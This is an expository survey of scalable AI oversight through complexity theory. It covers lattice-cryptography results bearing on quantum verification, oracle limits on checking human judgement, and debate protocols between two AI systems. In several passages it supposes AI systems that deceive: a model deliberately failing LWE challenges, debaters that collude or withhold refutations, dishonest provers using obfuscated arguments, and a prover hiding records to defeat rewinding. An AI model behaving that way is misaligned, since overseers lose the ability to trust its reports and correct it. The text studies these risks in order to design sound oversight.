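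### What the 2026 results mean for LWE

None of these results breaks the version of LWE that Mahadev's protocol uses. The November algorithm comes closest. In plain LWE, the coefficients are independent random numbers. In two structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, a short list of numbers generates a block of coefficients, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, its running time is n^O(log n), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

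CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on structured or unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic had briefed the group of cryptographers who wrote the assessment two weeks before it came out.

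Even the structured standards are safe for now. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. After it came out, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. It says that the computation required also grows exponentially with a power of the number of blocks, so the effect on real encryption may depend on whether anyone can improve this. The two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and add blocks for more security. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Still, Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai also quotes.

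The structured versions matter for AI oversight because most practical homomorphic encryption uses them. Such encryption typically gets its security from one large block, and the new algorithm gains most as block size grows. CIRG estimated the algorithm's resource requirements only for the two standards. An AI without a quantum computer couldn't use the algorithm in any case.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has even less direct bearing on plain LWE. One obvious way to apply it is to write an LWE problem as a logical formula and run the new algorithm. But a random problem with n unknowns has at least n equations with n coefficients each, so the formula has a length L of at least about n². To beat an ordinary attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, an algorithm would need to take fewer than about 2^√L. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) returns to a weaker conjecture from 1990, in which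 Stearns and Hunt proposed that no algorithm can take as few as 2^(L^0.99) steps. If they are right, this approach is far slower than the ordinary attack, though a cleverer approach might exist. Structured lattices need far fewer numbers to describe, and CIRG mentions recent classical attacks on them that use OpenAI's refutation and take slightly less than exponential time. In November, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) still assumed that no such attack exists for plain LWE.

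The joint statement is indirect evidence that LWE is hard to solve. Structured LWE is a special case of LWE, so a fast attack on plain LWE would probably have threatened ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If the companies are right that these standards are unaffected, they probably did not find such an attack. Outside researchers can't check this while the methods are secret, and the statement covers only what two companies have found so far.

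Two claimed quantum attacks on LWE have also failed. In April 2024 a researcher announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the researcher's later note that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found a bug in step nine, which the researcher could not fix. In August 2026 another proposed algorithm targeted the dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem that would yield a solution to LWE if solved fast enough. Bernstein (2026) soon reported a computer-checked proof, by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, that the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), which is exponential.

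The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an excellent time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just moving to new ones. In the best case, the mathematical problems that survive AI attacks will deserve more trust than before. This argument is good when developers report what their models tried, including the failures, as CIRG asks them to.

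It is less reassuring when the AI that might find the attack is also the prover. Barhoush and colleagues describe LWE as a falsifiable assumption, meaning that an efficient challenger can set problems and recognise whether an attacker has solved them. Anyone who breaks LWE can therefore demonstrate it, but they don't have to. Overseers could give a model LWE challenges before relying on the assumption, but a model that failed on purpose would look the same as one that couldn't solve them.

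Verification is less vulnerable than ordinary encryption to attacks discovered later. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them when someone finds an attack years later. A prover has to cheat during the conversation, so LWE only needs to remain unbroken until the prover's last answer.

### Changing the assumption, or using none

If someone finds a moderately fast attack on LWE, the verifier can increase the problem size, n. To square the attacker's work, the verifier has to double n if the attack takes 2ⁿ steps and quadruple it if the attack takes 2^√n. If the attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, going from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2²⁵⁶ means increasing n from about 2,500 to 65,536. Larger problems make the protocol slower for both sides, and no practical size is safe against a fast enough polynomial-time attack.

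The verifier can also change which hard problem its encryption relies on. Holler and Natarajan point out that protocols built with the compiler can use encryption based on different assumptions, since the protocols' proofs barely depend on how the encryption works. *Beyond LWE* (2026) considers which post-quantum assumptions would remain if someone solved the dihedral coset problem. Replacing structured LWE with plain LWE is the most conservative change, and Aaronson has long wondered why the standards bodies didn't accept the larger keys that plain LWE requires. More exotic alternatives have been studied less, so failed attacks on them are weaker evidence that they are secure.

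CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, and a verifier could do the same with proofs. It would run two protocols based on unrelated problems and accept a claim only if both protocols accept, so a prover would have to break both assumptions to have a false claim accepted. But an honest prover would have to do the work twice, and errors in either run could make the verifier reject a true claim. An AI that is good enough at mathematics might also break both assumptions.

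Verifying a quantum computer without a cryptographic assumption is harder. Tomer and Zhandry show that, with some minor caveats, a proof of quantumness with a fixed number of rounds and an efficient verifier either amounts to giving the prover a problem like factoring or requires a cryptographic assumption. The known ways to verify all of BQP without such an assumption need extra equipment or control, such as a verifier with a few qubits or provers that can't communicate.

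Another possibility for AI is to rewind the prover to a saved state so that it forgets the questions it has been asked. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* argues that, after the 2026 results, it is unclear whether it is prudent to rely on cryptographic assumptions to oversee AI. Its protocol uses no cryptography and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but only for computations that still give the same output when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The overseer must also control the prover's machine completely, because a prover that can store information outside the saved state can keep a record of the questions.

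## Human judgement as a black box

Much of the work people want from AI mixes calculation with opinion. Suppose a program splits a contract into 200 clauses, asks a lawyer whether each one is acceptable, and approves the contract if every answer is yes. Unlike the splitting and counting, the lawyer's opinions have no exact description, but anyone can get an opinion by asking the lawyer.

Complexity theorists represent such a task as an explicit computation that sometimes queries an oracle. Chen and colleagues use a circuit, a diagram of simple logical operations. Its ordinary gates compute AND, OR or NOT, and its oracle gates each send out a question and receive a yes or a no. Later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, if the lawyer rejects a clause, the program may submit a new draft of it.

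The model simplifies in several ways. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Each question counts as one step, even if the lawyer needs an hour to answer it. The prover can also consult the oracle without limit. No lawyer would agree to answer unlimited questions, so in practice the AI has to predict the lawyer's answers. The verifier's questions are the ones that take up the lawyer's time, and a protocol is useful if the verifier asks far fewer questions than the computation requires.

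### Where the proof of IP = PSPACE breaks

The formula "x or y" is enough to show how the proof of Shamir's theorem works and why it fails for a lawyer.

Suppose the prover claims that three of the four settings of x and y make the formula true. The verifier could try all four, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings, so it uses algebra instead. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces the formula with the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy, which gives the right value for each of the four settings. The claim is now that these four values add up to 3. The polynomial also has values at points such as x = 5, y = 3, which mean nothing in logic, and the protocol relies on them. Calculating modulo 23, it goes like this:

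1. The prover sends the sum p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), written as a polynomial in x. The honest answer is x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's polynomial equals 6 there, so the prover must now show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends p(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The honest answer is 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
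4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives −7, which is 16 modulo 23. The verifier calculates p(5, 3) itself, also gets 16, and accepts.

A prover that claims all four settings work has to send a wrong polynomial in the first step, because the right one gives a total of 3. The verifier accepts only polynomials of the form a + bx, and two different ones agree at no more than one value of x. The verifier, choosing at random, picks that value with probability at most 1/23. Otherwise the prover starts the next round with another false claim, which again goes undetected with probability at most 1/23. The verifier therefore accepts the false total with probability at most 2/23, and a larger prime makes this negligible. With n variables, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at one point instead of checking 2ⁿ settings. The full proof of IP = PSPACE has more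 steps, but it also ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point.

Suppose a lawyer's judgement replaces the formula. The variables x and y now indicate whether a contract includes an arbitration clause and a penalty clause, and the prover claims that the lawyer would accept three of the four versions. In the last step, the verifier needs the lawyer's value for x = 5 and y = 3, which don't describe any contract. The lawyer could make up a number, but nothing would connect it to the lawyer's opinions of the four real versions.

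The verifier could calculate the value from those opinions. If L is 1 for a version the lawyer accepts and 0 for one the lawyer rejects, the value is

8·L(0, 0) − 12·L(0, 1) − 10·L(1, 0) + 15·L(1, 1).

Changing any one of the four opinions changes this sum. With n optional clauses, the verifier would need all 2ⁿ opinions, so the protocol would save nothing.

The proof of IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativise. In 1988, before the theorem was proved, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some problems in coNP have no interactive proof, as Aaronson and colleagues recount. coNP includes claims such as "no setting satisfies this formula". Without an oracle, Shamir's theorem provides interactive proofs for all such claims.

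### The relativisation heuristic

Because of this failure, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team published a rule in June 2025 that results relevant to AI safety must relativise. The team reasons that a human verifier can answer questions, but nobody can write the verifier out as a circuit and evaluate that circuit at x = 5.

The team describes the rule as only a heuristic, partly because it has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which the team thinks could be good news because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The team also limits the rule to cases where something like a person does the verifying. A short program checks the answers of a self-proving model that finds greatest common divisors, so the model's designers can use any mathematics they like.

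Relativising is also not enough to make a result useful. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human judgement and its limits, but not the limits of the AI's own intuition, for which theorists have used a second oracle.

### One changed answer

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that a single prover often can't save the verifier a significant number of questions. They used the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are random but stay fixed once chosen. For any running time t, there is a computation of about t steps that no protocol can verify with a number of oracle questions that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the protocol has many rounds, the verifier spends more time than the computation itself, and soundness only has to protect against provers with limited computing power. If a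 computation involves no oracle questions, cryptographic proofs let a verifier check its t steps in time that grows only like a power of log t.

The contract example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the lawyer would accept all 200 clauses, and the verifier accepts the honest prover's claim that this is so with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose the lawyer would reject clause 137 but accept the rest. The claim is now false, so the verifier should accept it with probability at most 1/3. But a cheating prover can act exactly as the honest one did, as if the lawyer would accept clause 137. The verifier sees the same conversation unless it asks the lawyer about that clause.

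For the probability of acceptance to drop from 2/3 to 1/3, the verifier must ask about clause 137 at least a third of the time. The same is true of every other clause, so it asks at least 200/3 questions on average, or about 67. A verifier that always accepts good contracts and accepts bad ones at most 1% of the time must ask an average of at least 198.

Cryptography doesn't help, because the cheating prover does almost no extra work when it runs the honest prover's program and changes one answer. Extra provers don't help either if they cooperate, even in separate rooms, because they can agree beforehand to pretend the same thing. An opponent could help by telling the verifier to ask about clause 137.

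A random oracle would almost never approve all 200 clauses, so the formal theorem needs a computation that is just as sensitive when the answers are random. A simple example is computing whether the number of approvals is odd or even, because changing any single answer changes the result.

Barbara and colleagues also proved a theorem about claims that something exists, such as a document that passes a long series of the oracle's tests. For some claims of this kind that take about t steps to check, the total length of the prover's messages can't be o(t), even if the verifier can ask many more than t questions.

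Neither theorem covers every computation or every kind of oracle. Chen and colleagues have protocols for computations that give the same result when a few answers change. They have another for oracles that are themselves low-degree polynomials, which do have a value at x = 5, y = 3. Barbara and colleagues mention earlier work on oracles that come with digital signatures. If a lawyer signed each opinion, a prover could give a short proof that it had all 200 signed opinions. The verifier would then need to ask very little, but the lawyer would still have to read every clause.

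### Asking about every input at once

A quantum computer can query an oracle on many inputs at once, while a classical verifier can query it on only one at a time. The quantum computer's oracle gate takes a superposition of all n-bit strings x and multiplies the part belonging to each x by 1 or −1, depending on the oracle's output for x.

Older methods for verifying quantum computers have trouble with oracle gates. Aaronson and colleagues explain that the algebraic protocol fails here for the same reason it fails for the lawyer. Another one-prover protocol requires the verifier to calculate numbers that can depend on the sum of all the oracle's answers. Protocols with two entangled provers rely on tests that certify particular quantum operations, and nobody knows how to extend these tests to oracle gates.

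In April 2026 Aaronson and colleagues proved that BQP lies inside MIP relative to every oracle. The verifier checks the exponentially long table of quantum states described earlier, and oracle gates are the easiest gates to check. An oracle gate either leaves each number in the state unchanged or flips its sign, so the verifier reads the number before and after the gate and makes one classical query to the oracle.

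Two separated provers replace the table. The verifier sends the first prover the random choices that determine a check, and the prover returns every entry the check would read. The verifier then asks the second prover for one of those entries, as in the clause-and-variable game. The provers don't need to share entanglement, but they seem to need far more computing power than a quantum computer has.

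Bouland and colleagues used Forrelation, a problem Aaronson had invented for a different purpose, to prove their September theorem that one prover is not always enough. In *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, Aaronson recalls getting the idea for this kind of problem while floating in a swimming pool in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Forrelation

The oracle gives access to two functions, f and g, which assign 1 or −1 to every n-bit string. Their forrelation is

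Φ(f, g) = 2^(−3n/2) · Σ f(x) · (−1)^(x·y) · g(y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of strings x and y, and x·y is the number of positions in which both have a 1. The value lies between −1 and 1. It measures how well g matches the Fourier transform of f. In one version of the problem, Φ is either at least 0.6 or between −0.01 and 0.01, and the task is to decide which.

For n = 2, suppose f and g both equal −1 at the string 11 and 1 at the other three strings. Then Φ = 1. If g equals −1 at 10 instead, Φ = 0. In both cases g has three 1s and one −1, so Φ changes only because the −1 is in a different position relative to f's. For large n, the relationship between f and g is spread over so many values that a classical computer needs exponentially many queries to detect it.

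A quantum computer prepares an equal superposition of all strings, queries f, applies a Fourier transform, queries g and applies the transform again. The amplitude of the all-zero string is then Φ, so the probability of measuring that string is Φ². That probability is at least 36% in the first case and at most 0.01% in the second.

### Why one prover can't prove it

Bouland and colleagues compare two ways of choosing f and g. One sets every value with an independent coin flip. The other draws 2ⁿ independent random numbers from a bell curve, calculates their Fourier transform, and keeps only the signs. The signs of the original numbers give f, and the signs of the transformed numbers give g. A quantum computer can distinguish the two cases. The proof that a classical verifier can't, whatever the prover says, has four main steps:

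1. Write the best possible prover's chance of success as a tree. Where the verifier sends random bits, take an average over them. Where the prover replies, take the maximum over its possible replies. The depth of the tree is polynomial in n.
2. Replace each maximum with a smooth approximation. This gives a convex function, one that never curves downwards, with limits on how steep and how curved it can be.
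3. Change the independent random numbers gradually into the related ones. The function's average changes at a rate that depends on its curvature and on the correlation between each pair of numbers. No pair has a correlation above 2^(−n/2), which is small enough to keep the total change tiny.
4. Use convexity to control the error from keeping only the signs, since a sign jumps suddenly when a number passes zero.

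On average, the best prover's chances in the two cases differ by at most a polynomial in n divided by 2^(n/8). The prover may know which case it is in, but it cannot convince the verifier. A 2018 theorem by Ran Raz and Avishay Tal had already ruled out protocols with fewer than roughly n/log n rounds. The new theorem rules out protocols with any polynomial number of rounds.

The proof fails for two provers at the first step. A single prover sees the whole conversation, so its best reply can be chosen separately at each point in the tree. With two provers, each must give the same reply in every conversation that looks the same to it. Choosing the replies separately would let each prover use information that only the other has. The tree would have to include a choice of complete strategy for each prover in advance, and there are so many strategies that the smooth approximation becomes useless.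 The difference between one prover and two is real, because two separated provers can prove Forrelation claims using the table-based protocol.

Oral and Podder extended the result to error-free algorithms, showing that verification with one prover fails even though the quantum computer needs at most three queries. But some hard quantum problems have one-prover protocols relative to an oracle. Mantri constructed a problem that lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes that includes NP, but whose answer an efficient quantum prover can still prove to a classical verifier. The answer depends on a series of secrets, each encoded redundantly in a table. A false secret doesn't match many of the entries in its table, so the verifier can test it by checking a few entries at random.

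### Mahadev's protocol with an oracle

Bouland and colleagues' theorem concerns soundness against provers with unlimited computing power, so it does not directly rule out protocols like Mahadev's, which rely on cryptography. But they note that her protocol does not relativise either, because it depends on the hardness of learning with errors and on turning a circuit into an energy problem.

An arbitrary oracle might solve learning with errors, and a prover could then use it to work out the verifier's secret. This risk matters little when the oracle is human judgement, because lawyers can't solve learning with errors. The assumption that the problem stays hard for an AI that can consult a lawyer is hardly stronger than the original one.

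The method based on the energy problem fails for a different reason. In the one-gate example, the verifier could test the gate by measuring two qubits. An oracle gate can take an input of any length, and its output can depend on every bit, so measuring a few qubits can't show whether the gate worked correctly. Aaronson and colleagues leave open whether some other cryptographic protocol for BQP with one efficient prover could relativise.

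### From quantum oracles to lawyers

Together with the heuristic, these results suggest an argument against using one-prover quantum verification for judged tasks:

1. A judged task is a computation that consults a person, and the overseer can learn the person's judgements only by asking.
2. A protocol for judged tasks must therefore work with every oracle.
3. No one-prover protocol works for all of BQP with every oracle, unless it relies on cryptography. Mahadev's protocol does, but it has another step that fails with an oracle.
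4. So overseers of a single AI can't use these methods for judged tasks.

The second premise, the heuristic, is not a theorem. "Every oracle" includes functions that behave nothing like a person. A lawyer who accepts a clause will almost certainly accept it with a harmless comma added, while a random oracle's answers to the two versions would be unrelated. A protocol could exploit such regularities and work for lawyers even if it failed for other oracles. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for low-degree polynomials as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

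Oracle results can also mislead, because a proof that uses the formula's structure may avoid the obstacle. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle result would have misled in this way about coNP. An overseer usually can't use such a proof, because there is no formula for the lawyer's judgement. If the judge is a neural network with known weights, the overseer can use one, but it certifies only what the network would output.

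The third premise has a more serious problem. It is about computers that query the oracle in superposition, and a lawyer can't consider 2ⁿ contracts in superposition. If an AI asks only polynomially many classical questions, a polynomial-time verifier can ask the same questions itself. If the rest of the computation is also classical and takes polynomial time, the verifier can do all of it without a prover. If the AI uses a quantum computer between questions, the quantum parts contain no oracle gates, so protocols like Mahadev's could in principle check them.

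The 2026 quantum theorems therefore have very little bearing on human judges. Barbara and colleagues' theorem is much more relevant, because it concerns the number of ordinary questions asked. It is formally about random oracles, but the argument about clause 137 doesn't need randomness. It only requires that, as far as the overseer knows, any one of the clauses could be the single bad one. This is a realistic worry about a contract, and it limits what a single AI can prove about one.

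The limit depends on how many judgements the task needs, not on how much computation. Suppose an AI searches 100,000 old contracts for precedents and then asks the lawyer three questions. With a succinct argument, the AI can prove that it did the search as specified and used the three answers correctly, and the overseer can ask the lawyer the same three questions. The verification methods work well here because almost all of the task can be described exactly.

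When any one of 200 clauses can ruin a contract, an overseer who relies on a lawyer to check it can skip very few questions. To ask far fewer, the overseer has to redesign the task so that no single answer decides the result, or bring in an opponent with a reason to point out the bad clause.

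## Debate between two AI systems

Suppose the trainers of a contract-drafting AI also reward a second AI for exposing the first one's mistakes. If the second AI reports a mistake in clause 137, the lawyer checking the contract can read that clause and skip the rest. If it reports none, the lawyer has some evidence that the contract has no bad clauses.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob. Both see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss.

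In one example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The full case for the best answer is an enormous tree of points and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it, which here covers the passport but not, for example, the beaches. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score when two professionals finish a game, and the result is evidence about the opening.

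The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true of people and AI models is an empirical question, but there is a theorem for ideal players.

### A formula, move by move

To see what the game can settle, replace the human judge with a short program. Let x, y and z each be true or false, and suppose Alice claims:

There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z) true.

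Alice chooses the values that follow "there is", and Bob chooses the value that follows "for every". One game goes like this:

1. Alice sets x to true.
2. Bob sets y to true.
3. Alice sets z to false.
4. The judge checks the three clauses, finds that they all hold, and declares Alice the winner.

If Bob had set y to false, Alice would have set z to true and still won. Alice can win against either move, which is what the claim means, so the claim is true.

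If the order changes, so that Alice claims there are an x and a z that work for every y, she has to choose z before Bob chooses y. If z is true, Bob makes y true, and the third clause is false. If z is false, Bob makes y false, and the second clause is false. Alice's claim is therefore false, and Bob can win however she plays.

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings, and the judge checks only the one that the debaters reach. Any problem in PSPACE, meaning one that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, can be turned quickly into a formula of this kind, so debate between perfect players can settle it. Debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by exploring the branches of the game one at a time and reusing the same memory. Therefore DEBATE = PSPACE. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only problems in P, and with a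 single message from one adviser it could settle those in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs.

Counting primes shows what the extra turns achieve. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Alice must split the count at 50, and claims 15 primes below it and 11 above. Bob disputes the second number. Alice splits that range into 50 to 74 and 75 to 99, and claims 6 and 5. Bob again disputes the second number. After a few more splits, Alice is defending the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge refutes it by dividing 91 by 7. For numbers of n binary digits, the debate takes about n splits, and the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the claimed total and test whether one number is prime.

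### The same game with an oracle

Every move in a debate sets a variable to true or false, so the judge only has to evaluate the formula at true/false values. The IP = PSPACE protocol also needs values at points such as x = 5, y = 3, where an oracle, such as a lawyer's opinion on a case, is not defined. Because debate never uses such points, the proof that DEBATE = PSPACE still works when the formula contains any oracle, which means the result relativises.

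Two debaters can easily settle the Forrelation problem, which no single prover can handle for every oracle. Up to a known factor, Φ(f, g) is a sum of 2²ⁿ terms, each equal to 1 or −1. Alice states the total and then a subtotal for each half of the terms, and Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after 2n rounds, a single term remains, which the judge checks with one query to f and one to g.

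### An opponent who argues for the truth

In debate, the soundness condition includes Bob:

If a claim is false and Bob follows the honest strategy in the debate, the judge accepts the claim with probability at most ε, whatever strategy Alice uses.

The condition guarantees nothing if Bob keeps quiet about clause 137. Quantum verification does not need to assume that any prover will point out another's errors. Mahadev's verifier faces a single prover that may be entirely hostile, and in the protocols with two entangled provers, both may be conspiring against the verifier.

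Training is supposed to give Bob a reason to argue for the truth, even if Bob doesn't value honesty. This works if Bob plays to win and refuting lies is the best way to win. Because the game is zero-sum, two debaters can't both gain within the game by choosing not to refute each other. But a trained model may have picked up goals other than winning, and two copies of it would share those goals.

In 2013 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied a similar arrangement in cloud computing. A customer sends a computation to several servers and can identify the right answer with little computation of its own, as long as one server is honest. The customer can choose rival companies with separate owners, but an AI developer that trains both debaters from one model has less reason to expect them to act as rivals.

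### When the honest side can't keep up

Bob must also be able to win, which in both halving games means knowing the correct subtotals so that he can say which one is wrong. To count primes of up to n binary digits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. A quantum computer can estimate Φ with a few queries but has no efficient way to find the exact subtotals. It could therefore solve Forrelation and still lose a debate about it.

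The theorem about debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters are limited. Researchers who verify quantum computers already knew this difficulty. In theory, the IP = PSPACE protocol covers all of BQP, but its honest prover has to calculate sums that a quantum computer cannot.

A dishonest debater can exploit that limit. Suppose N is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. A fast test shows that N is composite without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor of N. At least one of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which. If he could do so repeatedly, he could factor N, but RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible for ordinary computers. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can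 make her argument with no more skill than Bob has, even though refuting it would take far more.

Barnes described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. They had come up when OpenAI had people debate physics questions, so the problem is not confined to cryptography. The judge can't reject every long argument that the other side calls flawed, because Alice can also claim that Bob's proof that the primality test works must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments and an accusation against each, and any step the judge checks will probably be correct.

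### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) sets a stricter requirement. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol, one AI system, Alice, writes out every step of the computation, including predictions of what the human would say. The other, Bob, names one step, and the judge checks it. Cross-examination lets the judge check that step without reading the others. If the computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the judge asks the human at most one question.

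An honest Bob no longer has to search for a hidden flaw, because he can run the same computation and look for a line that differs. Alice's trick with the factors of N also fails, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

People disagree with one another, so the paper also covers human judgements that are partly random. In a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, Alice might say that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. The debaters then jointly generate a random number, so that neither can steer the result, and use it to decide whether the review treats the study as flawed. If Bob thinks Alice's estimate is wrong, Bob stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people.

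This version requires that small errors in the proportions have little effect on the conclusion. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final "yes" by at most about Kδ. K is small when the computation averages a population's opinions, but large when it checks whether the number of people who say yes is odd or even, because one person can reverse the result.

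The number of human answers grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect differences of a fraction of a percent. Someone could probably reduce this number a great deal.

The protocol also loses much of what debate originally offered, because somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large change to a program, this means explaining why every piece of the code works. The protocol can't handle conclusions whose full justification is too long to write down, although the 2018 theorem covered such conclusions.

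### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to short debates that follow one branch of an argument. Its protocol was first released in June 2025. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

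Suppose Alice again claims that N is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. As far as either debater can tell, the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any of them. Bob knows that N is composite, so Bob answers that one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice earns almost nothing, because gaining much would require knowing which range contains the factor. Under the original rules, Alice would have won because neither debater could tell which range it was in.

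In each round, Alice earns a reward for predicting how Bob's new estimates conflict with the previous one. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover everything she lost earlier.

Honest debaters also need a limit on how much small errors in subclaims can affect a conclusion. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all of q subclaims has ρ = q. Without a limit on ρ, Bob could defend a badly wrong estimate by getting each of many subclaims slightly wrong, and Alice would find no single error worth attacking.

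Only an honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. If a dishonest Alice makes an unstable argument, an honest Bob can still win on average. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Claims that rest on mathematical proofs are at risk because one wrong line invalidates a proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims in Lean.

The theorem has four other limits:

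- It holds on average over a set of questions. In equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, but the wrong answers could be on the questions that matter most.
- It provides a suitable Bob for each Alice, so if Alice's strategy changes, Bob's may have to change too. Sound quantum protocols fix the verifier first and withstand every prover.
- Bob may need much more computation than Alice. The bound on the size of Bob's circuit includes a factor of 2³^q, which is already about a billion for ten subclaims. Here 2³^q stands for 2 to the power 3q.
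- The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob. It starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them wherever Alice can tell them from the truth, but each correction requires knowing the truth. Training would have to find Bob by some other means.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks for natural assumptions under which an efficient method would exist. The institute suspects that the exponential-time step in the proof is unavoidable in general.

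The main theorem in the first version was also wrong, because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the theorem and joined the paper as authors. The corrected definition of stability led to a simpler protocol.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

In October 2026, the same three and Brown-Cohen published that protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain it using the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a topic support it.

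Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without having an opinion about any of the papers, and the chance that Alice lied about it is at least 17/66, just over 1/4.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the outcome. Checking one of those 50 papers at random would catch the lie with probability only 1/50. The rules allow Bob to object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

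Fractional block sensitivity extends this idea to any rule for combining answers. Let f be the rule and z the list of answers Alice gives to the subclaims. A set B of these answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them changes the conclusion. Now give each answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

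fbs(f, z) = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the answers in each sensitive block.

When Alice claims 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and the total is about 3.9. When she claims 50, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, and the total is 50. For a contract that needs all 200 clauses to be acceptable, the total is 200.

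The rules set a limit ρ on this number. If Alice's argument is within the limit, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her wrong answers would correct it, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

A person may be unable to say whether a paper is sound, so Alice must defend the chosen subclaim in the same way. After d levels, the question is simple enough for a person to answer. Bob reaches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions would catch a false claim 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, a full check would require answering about 9.5 billion questions.

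This protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. Alice still has to know the answers to the subclaims, and people still have to agree that the subclaims settle the claim.

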